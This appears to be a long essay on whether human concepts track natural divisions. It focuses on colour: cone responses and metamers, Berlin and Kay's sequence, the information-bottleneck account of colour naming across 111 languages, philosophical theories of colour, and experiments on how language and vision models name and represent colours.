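If the world has natural divisions, people may not have found all of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that machines already have concepts without human equivalents. They also expect that even machine concepts that look human will prove different on careful inspection. One of their examples is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Some general pattern may have led to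 the move, but nobody has yet identified it.

Schut and colleagues, whom Hewitt and colleagues cite, extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people lacked the concepts but could learn them. It is evidence against the idea that human categories already include all the useful ones, but it fits well with the idea that different minds can find the same divisions. The concepts helped AlphaZero win because of the rules of chess, which are the same for a grandmaster.

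Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because such machines can, by definition, do things people don't yet know how to do. They also point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. These cases are harder for the natural-category view, since people see no relevant difference between the prompts. But a system may also make a distinction because of a flaw in its training, so an odd distinction isn't necessarily a useful concept.

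They propose coining new words, because calling something inside a network its concept of "good", for instance, encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human concept. To make a new word that a model can use, they add it to the model's vocabulary and use pairs of better and worse responses to adjust only the numbers that represent it. The model's behaviour therefore changes only when the word appears in a prompt.

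Two of the three experiments used new words to teach human concepts to a language model called Gemma. One word made it much more likely to write answers of a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7 when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. The word greatly improved its chances.

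In the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues instead trained a word on the responses that Gemma itself rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave one in effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to provide an unsafe recipe, which suggests that it rates refusals as bad answers. The effect on its ratings was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The experiment shows that a new word can help people explore a model's standard of quality. It does not establish that the model has a concept people could not already express, since "effusive and not a refusal" is ordinary English.

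### Where the view works and where it struggles

The natural-category view is most convincing for animals. Members of a species share ancestors, so their properties occur together. Someone who hears barking behind a fence can predict teeth, fur and a wagging tail. Other species benefit from some of the same divisions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear recordings of these calls, they climb, look up or scan the ground, respectively. The monkeys' needs matter, since the three predators require different escapes, but the calls also follow real differences between animals.

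Xie and Alanwar also report that researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of "penguin" among 100 people, but in most cases these are probably different conceptions of the same birds.

Solid objects are another good example. The parts of a stone move together, so a system that locates one part can predict where the rest will be. Sight, touch and sonar can all detect this shared movement. But it explains only why different minds would treat a chair as one thing. Grouping that chair with a beanbag under the word "chair" depends on what people do with both.

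Colour is a harder case for this view because colour categories depend on the eye that receives the light. Light carries information about a surface over long distances, but eyes with different receptors retain different information from it. Colour categories also predict little else about an object, since a ruby, a tomato and a fire engine share almost nothing apart from being red. Even a colour vocabulary with the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, as defined by the information bottleneck, is efficient only for a particular kind of colour vision. Huh and colleagues found that similarities between colours, estimated from how often they occur together in photographs, roughly match those that people perceive, but cameras are designed to suit human eyes.

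Smell has the same difficulty, and words like "stench" also express a reaction to the smell. Rotting meat disgusts people but attracts blowflies. A machine with chemical sensors might well form a category for rotting meat, because decay has many predictable effects, but nothing about the meat alone would lead it to treat the smell as foul.

Words for motives depend on people even more directly, but a machine might need them anyway, because human motives have distant effects. Knowing that a landlord is greedy helps to predict next year's rents, so a system that predicts what people do would benefit from a category for greed. Similarly, any system that predicts traffic needs to separate red lights from green ones, whatever its sensors, because drivers respond to them differently. A category that began with human eyes or interests can therefore become useful to any system that deals with people.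 This would give a machine a reason to track what people call "greedy" or "red", but not people's reasons for caring about the difference.

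## How far colour words depend on human eyes

Colour is a good test of how much human senses shape concepts, because vision scientists know fairly exactly which information about light the eye keeps and which it loses. Researchers have also asked speakers of more than a hundred languages to name the same set of colours. They can use both kinds of evidence to estimate how much of a colour vocabulary follows from human eyes and how much from other things, such as what people need to talk about.

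### From a spectrum to three numbers

Daylight is a mixture of wavelengths, and a lemon reflects some of them more than others. An instrument that measured the reflected light every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, roughly the range people can see, would record 31 numbers. The eye reduces the same light to three, one for each type of cone, the receptor cells for colour vision. The three types are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs, so a little light at a wavelength it absorbs well can have the same effect as a lot of light at one it absorbs poorly.

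For each cone type *k*, the response is a weighted sum:

$$c_k=\sum_{\lambda}E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,s_k(\lambda)$$

Here *E*(λ) is the light that falls on the surface at wavelength λ, *R*(λ) is the proportion that the surface reflects, and *sₖ*(λ) is the sensitivity of cone type *k*. Many different sets of 31 numbers produce the same three sums, one for each cone type, which is why different spectra can look alike. Such spectra are called metamers.

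A phone screen has no yellow lights, so it shows a lemon by lighting red and green dots. The table compares a pure yellow light of 580 nanometres with a mixture of green light at 540 and red light at 640. The sensitivities are simplified to make the sums easy, and the short-wave cones hardly respond to any of these lights.

| Light | Long-wave cones | Medium-wave cones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit of green | 8 | 10 |
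| 1 unit of yellow | 10 | 7 |
| 1 unit of red | 3 | 1 |
| 2 units of yellow | 20 | 14 |
| 1 unit of green and 4 of red | 8 + 12 = 20 | 10 + 4 = 14 |

The last two lights look identical to a person, but a sensor with separate bands at 540, 580 and 640 nanometres would read 0, 2, 0 for the pure yellow and 1, 0, 4 for the mixture. Those readings alone would give no reason to call both lights by the same word.

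Byrne and Hilbert report reasons to think that metamers, which look the same colour to people despite having different spectra, are uncommon among natural objects, although modern colour technology produces many near matches. A sensor that measures many wavelength bands would therefore probably agree with a person about which leaves match, and disagree more often about dyes, paints and screens.

Human vision also affects which colours seem alike. People see purple as closer to blue than to green, but the reason is not obvious from the typical reflectance curves that Byrne and Hilbert show for the three colours. According to opponent-process theory, the visual system compares the cones' responses. In a simplified version, one signal is reddish when the long-wave response exceeds the medium-wave response and greenish when it is the other way round. A second signal, yellowish or bluish, compares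 the sum of those two responses with the short-wave response. Orange can therefore look both reddish and yellowish, but nothing looks both reddish and greenish.

Human eyes differ, even among people who pass the standard tests for normal colour vision. Byrne and Hilbert describe an experiment in which 50 people picked out the green that was neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres from someone's own choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. In another experiment, 50 men fell into two groups because of a common variation in the gene for the long-wave pigment. The lens also yellows with age, which makes purple things look redder. These people all use the word "green" without much trouble, so sharing a colour word can't require identical eyes.

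### A map of the colours people see

CIELAB, the colour map used earlier to compare people with language models, takes three numbers based on human colour matching and converts them into a position on three scales: dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow. The conversion stretches some regions and squeezes others to fit the differences people see. The resulting map is lopsided, with vivid yellows far out on the light side.

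The map contains far more colours than any language has words for. Papineau (2015) says in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* that people can detect differences among well over a million surfaces when they see them side by side. When they see the surfaces one after another, most can reliably judge only a few dozen as the same or different. The usual explanation is that memory loses the detail. Papineau suggests instead that vision may have only a limited number of responses to a single surface, plus a separate ability to notice that two neighbouring surfaces differ.

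On either explanation, a word for each of a million shades would be useless to someone describing curtains she saw yesterday. But a few dozen words would be several times the number of common colour words in English, so human vision doesn't by itself determine how many colour words a language has or where the boundaries between them lie.

### Berlin and Kay's order

Many anthropologists and linguists once thought that each language divided colours up more or less as it pleased. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued against this in *Basic Color Terms* (1969). They studied basic colour terms, which are common words that apply to things of every kind. This excludes "blond", which describes little besides hair, and "crimson", which names a kind of red. English has eleven basic terms. Berlin and Kay proposed that languages acquire such terms in a nearly fixed order:

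1. a word for dark colours and one for light colours;
2. red;
3. green and yellow, in either order;
4. blue;
5. others, such as brown, purple, pink, orange and grey.

Critics objected that Berlin and Kay had interviewed speakers of only 20 languages, many of whom lived near San Francisco and also spoke English. In response, field workers for the World Color Survey went to speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies and asked them to name 330 colour chips. The chips covered 40 hues at 8 levels of lightness, each in the most vivid version available, plus 10 shades from white through grey to black.

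The survey partly supported both sides. In many languages, the colours people pick as the best examples of their colour words cluster near those English speakers would call white, black, red, green, yellow and blue. But the boundaries between colour words differ, and speakers of some languages have no agreed name for large parts of the grid. Stephen Levinson, who studied Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea, was among those who argued that colour categories may emerge gradually in these parts of the grid rather than in complete stages.

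There is also evidence that infants who have not yet learned to speak have colour categories resembling common patterns in the survey. But the words people know have some effect on how similar two colours look to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) concludes that universalists and relativists have both qualified their positions in important ways.

Neither side's question has to have a yes-or-no answer, which is part of the difficulty. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recommend measuring how closely languages follow a proposed universal, so that one exception doesn't rule out the whole pattern. Within a language, too, people agree more on the names of some colours than others. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people to name 18 samples in Kazakh, Russian or English. About 94% of the answers for a vivid,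 light yellow were words for yellow, compared with 20% for an equally vivid yellow of medium brightness.

The sample was small, most answers were in Russian, and people responded through an online form, so their screens may have varied. The study also counted a Russian word for lettuce-green separately from "green", which lowered the apparent agreement about greens. Still, a theory of colour words should explain why people agree about some colours and not others.

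### A speaker, a listener and a trade-off

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues treat a vocabulary as a way of compressing colours into words. A vocabulary with a word for every shade would be accurate but take a lot of effort to use, while one with a single word would take no effort but convey nothing. They suggest that languages come close to the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and effort.

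The model works as follows:

1. A speaker has a colour in mind, but not with perfect precision. Her meaning, *m*, is a set of probabilities over colours. It is highest at one chip and falls off with distance in CIELAB, in the shape of a bell curve.
2. A distribution *p*(*m*) gives the communicative need for each meaning, or how often speakers have to express it.
3. The speaker chooses a word *w* with probability *q*(*w*|*m*). The probabilities allow her to call a borderline chip "blue" on some occasions and "green" on others.
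4. The listener hears the word and works out what the speaker probably had in mind, by averaging the meanings that the word could express and weighting each by how likely it is.

Complexity is the amount of information about the speaker's meaning that her choice of word carries. With *M* for the meaning and *W* for the word, it is:

$$I(M;W)=\sum_{m,w}p(m)\,q(w\mid m)\log_2\frac{q(w\mid m)}{q(w)}$$

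Here *q*(*w*) is how often the speaker uses the word overall. If she uses each word equally often whatever the meaning, each fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the complexity is 0 bits.

Accuracy, *I*(*W*;*U*), is how much information the word, *W*, gives the listener about the colour itself, *U*. It is highest when the listener's beliefs match the speaker's. Even then it cannot exceed what the speaker knew, so her uncertainty about the colour limits it.

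An efficient vocabulary minimises

$$F=I(M;W)-\beta I(W;U)$$

where β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity. This is the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues had introduced in 1999 for other purposes.

Suppose there are only four colours, red, yellow, green and blue, and people need to mention them equally often. A single word for all four has a complexity of 0 bits. Two words, one for red and yellow and one for green and blue, have a complexity of 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four words have a complexity of 2 bits. If the speaker always knows which colour she means, accuracy equals complexity in each case, so four words are best whenever β is above 1.

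Now suppose some colours are hard to tell apart. When the speaker sees red, she gives a probability of 75% to red and 25% to yellow, and the reverse when she sees yellow. The same goes for green and blue. Four words still take 2 bits, but they now convey only 1.19 bits about the colour. The last row of the table adds a speaker with four words who uses the neighbouring colour's word one time in five. Lower scores are better.

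| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | *F* if β = 2 | *F* if β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Four words, used strictly | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −3.94 |
| Four words, used loosely | 1.28 | 1.07 | −0.85 | −4.05 |

The best vocabulary has two words if β is 2. If β is 5, four words are better, but only if the speaker uses them loosely, because a sharp boundary between colours she can barely distinguish adds more complexity than its benefit justifies. The model thus explains inconsistent naming, which earlier theories of efficient colour vocabularies had treated as noise or ignored.

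### The test on 111 languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the model to the 110 languages of the World Color Survey and to English. For each language, they set *q*(*w*|*m*) to the share of speakers who gave each name to a chip. They calculated the complexity and accuracy of the whole vocabulary and compared them with the curve of the best trade-offs possible under the model's assumptions about vision and needs.

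All the languages came close, with an average shortfall of 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 for a rival model with sharp boundaries and complexity measured by the number of words. These averages exclude 15 surveyed languages for which some colour chips had too few responses.

To test whether any sensible-looking vocabulary would come close to the curve, Zaslavsky and colleagues invented 39 variants of each language. They made each variant by shifting all the language's categories sideways by the same amount across the 40 columns of hues. A shift of a few columns might turn a category for reds into one for oranges. Each variant keeps the number of categories and their shapes on the grid, but the categories cover different colours.

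In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than all 39 variants, and in the other 7% it was more efficient than most of them. The grid is regular in hue, so the real vocabularies are more efficient because their categories fit the lopsided space of colours that people see. This is good evidence that human vision influences colour vocabularies, since the result would be hard to explain if each language's boundaries were arbitrary.

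Zaslavsky and colleagues also tried 1,800 artificial vocabularies with randomly placed and shaped categories. These fell short by 0.33 bits on average, so they too were less efficient than real languages. The comparison with real languages gave similar results when the researchers replaced CIELAB with CIELUV, another standard map.

The best-fitting value of β averaged 1.03, but this number depends on how precisely the researchers assumed people see colours. When they assumed much greater uncertainty about each colour, β rose to 1.77. A value near 1 is therefore weak evidence that speakers everywhere care almost equally about simplicity and accuracy. The finding that languages lie near the curve is more robust than the value of β.

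### How categories split

The model also suggests how a vocabulary might grow. At β = 1, one category covers every colour. As β rises, the best vocabulary changes gradually, but at certain values a new category appears. At first, speakers use its word for some chips only some of the time. Later, the word becomes the usual one for part of the colour space. This combines Berlin and Kay's stages with the gradual change that Levinson and others described.

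For example, Agarabi, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, spoken in Ivory Coast, each have six main colour categories. Dyimini speakers largely agree on which chips are blue, while Agarabi speakers agree much less. The model places the two languages a short distance apart, just after the point where blue appears. Culina, an Amazonian language, has a green category, but its name is not the most common one for any chip, so a map of the most common names would not show it.

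However, the first steps of the predicted sequence are wrong. In the model, yellow is the first category to separate, followed by black, white and red. The simplest vocabularies in the survey have categories for black, white and red but no dominant one for yellow. Yellow comes first in the model because vivid yellows stick out in CIELAB. With CIELUV, red appears much earlier. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the simplest vocabularies may be slightly less efficient than they could be. Alternatively, CIELAB may misrepresent how different yellow looks from other colours, or people with few colour words may seldom need one for yellow.

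### What people need to talk about

The third possibility suggests that people with the same eyes but different things to talk about should divide colours differently. In the four-colour example, suppose that 90% of conversations about colour concern red or yellow, split equally between them, and that speakers can tell all four colours apart perfectly. Two words separating red and yellow from green and blue would convey only 0.47 bits, while a word for red and another for everything else would convey 0.99 bits.

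Nobody has a record of how often speakers of 110 languages need to mention each colour, so Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data. They assumed that languages make finer distinctions where people have more use for them. They derived the estimates from one group of languages and tested them on another, to avoid fitting the estimates to the languages they were testing. They also tried two other estimates, one that treated all colour chips as equally important and one based on photographs.

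The table compares the results. Mismatch is 0 if the model's vocabulary groups the chips exactly as the real one does and 1 if the two groupings are unrelated.

| Estimate of needs | Average shortfall (bits) | Mismatch in all names | Mismatch in most common names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From naming in other languages | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| All chips equal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| From photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

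When all chips are weighted equally, the model's only information about colours comes from human vision. Languages still come fairly near the limit, and 98% of them score better than all their rotated variants. But the model predicts the actual categories poorly, and using the estimated needs improves those predictions a great deal. Human vision therefore seems to narrow the range of efficient vocabularies without determining which one people use. The improvement may not all come from needs, because an estimate based on how people name colours could also reflect other influences on naming or compensate for errors in CIELAB.

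The photographs came from Edward Gibson and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that colour naming reflects how useful colours are. They found that the objects people might want to mention tend to have warm colours, such as reds and yellows, while backgrounds tend to have cool ones. Speakers in many languages also convey warm colours more efficiently. The poor result in the last row is weak evidence against this idea, because Gibson's group had measured only 80 of the chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues had to fill in the rest, and the method gave black and white an implausibly low importance.

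In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Colors* (2021), Colin Twomey and colleagues estimated how often speakers of each of 130 languages need to refer to different colours. They found that the need was 30 times as high for some regions of colour space as for others, and highest for the colours of salient objects, including the ripe fruit that primates eat. Needs also differed between languages, partly according to where the speakers lived and what grew there. Like Zaslavsky's estimates, these are based on naming patterns, not recordings of conversation, but the link with fruit is independent evidence that they reflect something in people's lives.

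Giving each language its own needs also helps with a limitation of the 2018 model. That model uses the same needs for every language, so languages can differ only in how far they have moved along a single path. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), while English has one basic word for both. Russian may be further along the path, or it may have taken a different one because of its speakers' history or needs, or because of an accident that later generations copied.

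### A machine with other sensors

The formulas for complexity and accuracy apply to any speaker and listener, but their inputs depend on humans: the distances between colours, the speaker's uncertainty about each colour, and the communicative needs. With different inputs, the same calculation will usually give a different vocabulary. Two machines with many-band sensors that talked only to each other might do best with separate words for pure yellow and for the mixture of red and green, and might have little use for a category like red.

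A machine that talks to people can still work out how the two lights look to them by multiplying its readings by the sensitivities of human cones. Readings of 0, 2, 0 and 1, 0, 4 both give 20 and 14, so the machine can predict that a person would see the same yellow. But no calculation can recover information that a machine's sensors did not record. A camera with three broad receptors unlike human cones might distinguish these two lights but confuse other pairs that people can tell apart.

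Even with enough bands in its sensor, a machine must correct for lighting to name colours as people do. The light from a tomato changes when someone carries it from a sunny garden into a kitchen with yellowish lamps, but the tomato still looks red. The machine also needs to know what surrounds a patch to predict what people will call it, because, as Byrne and Hilbert note, an object that looks brown against a light background will look orange against a dark one.

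With these corrections, the machine could predict which surfaces look alike to people, but not where a particular language separates one colour from another. Two speakers with equally good vision may put the same chip on different sides of the line between green and blue because one speaks Agarabi and the other English. The machine would need names for some sample colours, or enough information about the speakers' needs to predict the names. It can get either kind of information without having eyes or needing to find ripe fruit. This doesn't establish whether existing models divide colours in this way.

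The calculation used for colours may also work for other vocabularies if CIELAB is replaced with a different map of meanings. Researchers have found a similar balance between simplicity and accuracy in words for relatives, which do not depend on human eyes.

### Whether the colours are in the things

The philosopher David Hilbert argues in *Color and Color Perception* (1987) that colours can be real properties of surfaces even though the human visual system gives a limited and idiosyncratic picture of the world. He calls this view anthropocentric realism, and it is an early version of the reflectance theory he later developed with Byrne. On this view, tomatoes need not be red only in people's minds, even if human vision and human needs both help to draw the boundaries of "red".

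One advantage of the theory is that it avoids a conflict between species. Bees and goldfish presumably pick out different groups of reflectances, and the same surface can belong to all of these groups. A goldfish and a person who see different colours in one object may therefore both be right.

In *Reflectance Realism and Colour Constancy*, Chirimuuta questions the scientific support for Hilbert's view. Hilbert had appealed to evidence that the visual system recovers surface reflectance from the light reaching the eye. Chirimuuta argues that researchers interpret this evidence differently because they already hold different theories of colour and perception, so the evidence can't show which theory is right.

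Dispositionalism, which defines redness by how things look to normal observers in normal conditions, has a different problem. The philosopher C. L. Hardin objects that there is no principled way to say which observers or conditions count as normal. For example, if one chip looks pure green to half of the 50 people who disagreed about green and slightly blue to the rest, it seems arbitrary to call either half normal. *Physicalism and objective colour* (Levine, 1998) explains that Hardin concludes that people have colour experiences but objects have no colours. Byrne and Hilbert accept that many people may be wrong about exact shades, but reply that they can still be right that the chip is green, just as someone with imperfect eyesight can see that a table is square without judging its angles exactly.

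Primitivists hold that colours are simple properties of objects, and that reflectances do not explain them. Because perceivers differ, some primitivists say that an object has many colours at once, each visible to a different kind of perceiver. On this view, a machine with its own kind of sensor might detect colours that no person has seen. The English word "red" would not refer to them, but the machine would be no more mistaken about them than a bee is about the colours of flowers.

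These theories differ on whether a machine that calls a tomato "red" says something true, and on what makes it true, but they don't predict different answers from the machine. On Hardin's view the tomato isn't red, but a machine could still learn which objects people call red, and a shopper who asked it for red tomatoes would get the ones she wanted.

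## Whether machines divide colours as people do

A program can resemble people in how it names colours or in which colours it represents as similar. Researchers have tested language models for both, and the results seem to conflict. Some models name colours almost as English speakers do, but the internal representations of other recent models matched human colour vision only weakly.

### Colour words in text-only models

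In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models much smaller than today's chatbots. For comparison with people, they used the names that 51 English speakers had given to the 330 chips of the World Color Survey. For each of the 18 most common names, they calculated the average position in CIELAB of the chips given that name. They then put each name into 366 plain sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the numbers that represented it inside each model.

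Names whose colours were close together in CIELAB also tended to be close together in the models. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 with these sentences, on a scale where 1 means that the model and CIELAB rank the similarities in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. At 0.24, the two agree about 62% of the time on questions like whether red is closer to orange or to green. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match disappeared. But fastText, the much simpler program that did so well with invented Italian words, did about as well as BERT, scoring 0.23. The way people use colour words reflects how colours look, as the pattern view predicts, but these models captured this only weakly.

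In a second test, Abdou and colleagues looked for a linear formula that would turn the model's numbers for a chip into the chip's position in CIELAB. This worked much better, but most of the success may come from how people named the chips. The researchers represented each chip by averaging the model's numbers for the words people had used for it, so a chip that half the speakers called blue and half called green was midway between the two words, wherever the model had put them. A flexible enough formula could then do well even if the model represented each word by an arbitrary list of numbers.

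The match in the first test was better for warm colours than for cool ones. It was worse for colour words that tend to appear with particular other words, presumably because a phrase like "green card" contains little information about how green looks.

### Naming 330 chips

In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models to name all 330 chips in English. The models ranged from GPT-2, from 2019, to Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3. Each question gave a chip's red, green and blue values as numbers between 0 and 1, and asked the model to choose one of 14 names, including "peach", "lavender" and "maroon". The model received one chip at a time, with no record of its earlier answers.

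No model divided colours exactly as English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came close, but many others made fewer distinctions than English speakers, and some produced no coherent categories at all. Larger models generally did better, as did models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. But Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion adjustable weights and instruction tuning, still did not fit English well.

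Two models, Olmo 2 and a version of Qwen 2.5 that received images, fitted English poorly, but their colour vocabularies resembled that of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey. Neither model is likely to have learned much from Mayoruna text. They probably made a few coarse distinctions that suited human vision, and Mayoruna happens to make similar ones.

Imel and Zaslavsky also tested Olmo 2 at different points in its training. Its colour naming came only slightly closer to English during the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion tokens of text. The match then improved sharply within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, which used a smaller, curated collection that included examples of instructions. The model may already have had much of the information about colours but been unable to use it to answer questions.

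Some of the models accept images, so Imel and Zaslavsky also showed them a square of each colour instead of the three numbers. This helped the smaller models but not the larger ones, and sometimes made the results worse. A larger model seems to get as much from the numbers as from the picture, which makes sense because a digital picture of a plain square is little more than the same three numbers repeated.

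The four best models did much worse when given CIELAB coordinates, although CIELAB fits human vision better. Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a key difference between how models and people represent colour. But a person given three CIELAB coordinates couldn't name the colour either. The models probably learned to read red, green and blue values but not CIELAB coordinates, because people often write the former online beside colour names and rarely use CIELAB.

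These results give the pattern view some support, though the two best models had learned from images as well as text. Imel and Zaslavsky cite clearer evidence from 2024, when Marjieh and colleagues found that several models, including the text-only Mistral 7B, could recover the colour categories of English and Russian from hex codes. As with GPT-4's colour ratings, the numbers in all these tests were already based on human vision. The models therefore had to learn where speakers separate blue from green, but not which spectra look alike to people.

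### Invented words passed down a chain

A model that names colours like an English speaker might just be repeating English. To find out whether models would arrive at human-like categories without familiar words, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's training examples:

1. The model receives random pairings of chips with invented words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". There are six examples for each word, and the prompt describes the three numbers for each chip only as "features", without mentioning colour.
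2. The model labels all 330 chips, one at a time. Each prompt also includes its ten most recent answers.
3. A random sample of these labels, again six for each word, becomes the set of examples for the next generation.
4. The process continues for up to 13 generations, or stops early if the model uses one word for everything twice in a row.

With six words there are only 36 examples, so the model has to guess most of the labels. If it is biased towards some kinds of category, its guesses will lean towards them, and the effect builds up over the generations. A mathematical result shows that if all the learners are ideal Bayesian reasoners with the same expectations, the vocabularies at the end of a long enough chain reflect only those expectations and not the starting point. Neither people nor language models fit this description exactly, and 13 generations is a short chain.

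Xu, Dowman and Griffiths had done the experiment with people in 2013. They ran 20 chains of 13 generations, with four chains for each vocabulary size from two to six words. The vocabularies started out random but became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Imel and others later found that the vocabularies the chains produced were also nearly as efficient as the information bottleneck allows.

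Imel and Zaslavsky used the same starting examples for four large models and added a harder version with 14 words. All four models moved towards efficient vocabularies and made most of that progress within about four generations. But only Gemini 2.0's vocabularies covered the whole range from simple to complex found in human languages. Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 ended up with simple ones. When the researchers shifted all the categories sideways across the hues, Gemini's vocabularies became less efficient, as the vocabularies of real languages do. This test was less conclusive for the other models.

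Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the three weaker models had trouble using dozens of examples at once. With 14 words there were 84 examples, and only Gemini passed a check of whether it could still label them correctly, though not every time. If this explains the weaker results, newer models may well do better, since all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

They conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and are not merely imitating their training data. The evidence for a bias is good, but the bias could still come from what people have written about colour. Gemini may have recognised the three numbers as a colour and used "Tovo" to mean something like red. Its vocabularies were more efficient than those of a simpler learner that only grouped similar sets of numbers, which suggests that Gemini was using more than the numbers.

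A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Imel and Zaslavsky gave Gemini four invented words and 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini struggled when they described each circle by two numbers, but when they showed it pictures, its categories became compact over the generations, as they had for colours. Their explanation for the trouble with numbers is that colours are common online in many forms, while probably no text links those pairs of numbers to circles. This is sensible, but it implies that Gemini's success with colours depended on having learned what the numbers for colours mean.

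### A weak match inside the models

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) come to a less favourable conclusion about text-only models. They gave models descriptions that people had written for particular colours, without asking the models to name anything, and compared the models' internal representations of the descriptions with the colours' positions in CIELAB. They also compared how the models represented descriptions of the same colours in different languages. Five of the six models took only text, and all six dated from 2023 to 2024.

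Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two tables of similarities:

1. For every two descriptions, the distance *d* between them becomes a similarity, $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. This is 1 if the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as it grows. The value of σ is the typical distance in that table.
2. The researchers adjust each table so that every row and column averages zero, and then scale it so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.
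3. They multiply each entry in one table, *Aᵢⱼ*, by the matching entry in the other, *Bᵢⱼ*, and add up the results:

$$\text{alignment}=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}$$

Two identical tables have an alignment of 1, but small tables can score well above 0 even when they disagree. For example, if one table treats red and orange as the same and blue as completely different, while another treats orange and blue as the same and red as completely different, their alignment is 0.25.

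Loyola and colleagues therefore had to check whether sample size affected their results. Their full collections contained thousands of descriptions, but their set of standard colour chips had only 122. The first row of the table below comes from English samples that they cut to the same size. The ranges cover the five text-only models.

| Comparison | Best layer | Final layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
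| With CIELAB, 122 English descriptions | 0.20–0.26 | 0.08–0.17 |
| With CIELAB, descriptions with a basic colour word | 0.31–0.41 | 0.06–0.16 |
| With CIELAB, descriptions without one | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Between languages | 0.60–0.71 (first layer) | 0.29–0.56 |

Across the whole study, alignment with CIELAB mostly ranged from 0 to 0.2, and alignment between languages from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour *language*, which different languages partly share, rather than a geometry of colour perception. They attribute the decline in the later layers to the models' task of predicting the next word, for which the exact shade in a phrase like "dark green" may not matter much.

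The low scores are partly due to the descriptions. One person called a colour "shark skin", and another used the French for "girlfriend". A good representation of "shark skin" has to include information about sharks, so it should not sit next to every other phrase for a greyish colour. People would also score poorly if they judged the similarity of such phrases by their whole meaning. With basic colour words, the best layers scored three to four times as high.

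It is also easier to get a high score when comparing two languages than when comparing a language with CIELAB. The same model processes both languages, which often share some words or parts of words, while CIELAB has only colour in common with the model. So a higher score between languages doesn't by itself show that what they share is only linguistic.

The models contain more information about colour than the overall scores suggest. Loyola and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell warm colours from cool ones using the model's internal numbers, and the classifier for Mistral 7B's sixth layer was right 96.7% of the time. So a model can contain the information needed to sort colours even if colour explains little of how it arranges whole phrases. This removes most of the apparent conflict with the naming experiments, in which the model was told in the question that only the colour mattered.

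### Models that take in pictures

A model that learns from pictures does not necessarily name colours as people do. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed plain squares of 330 colours to six models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. For the 111 colours that people name consistently, the models gave the human name 83% to 100% of the time. Across all 330, they agreed with standard mathematical models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time. But people also disagree about many of the additional colours, so it would be unreasonable to expect a score near 100%.

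The researchers then had the models name each of 957 colours 100 times, with any name allowed. All the models shared a core of 21 names, which made up about two-thirds of the answers. Beyond that they differed a great deal. GLM4.1V called a wide range of colours simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "dark blue" and so on. GLM4.1V was also much more consistent. It had 24 names that it gave to at least one colour all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 had two. The systems worked best in English and Chinese, and the choice of language model affected the names independently of how the system processed images. The range of colours a name covers therefore seems to depend on the language model as well as on the image processing.

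Networks that learn from pictures without any words provide a better test of the view that most human categories follow divisions in the world. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven vision networks with a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. Masked autoencoders, which learn without words by filling in hidden parts of pictures, matched it best. Their similarity structure correlated with the human model's at 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the best of the other networks. The gap widened when Igali and Shamoi removed the part of the correlation that distance in CIELAB could explain, leaving 0.47 against 0.28.

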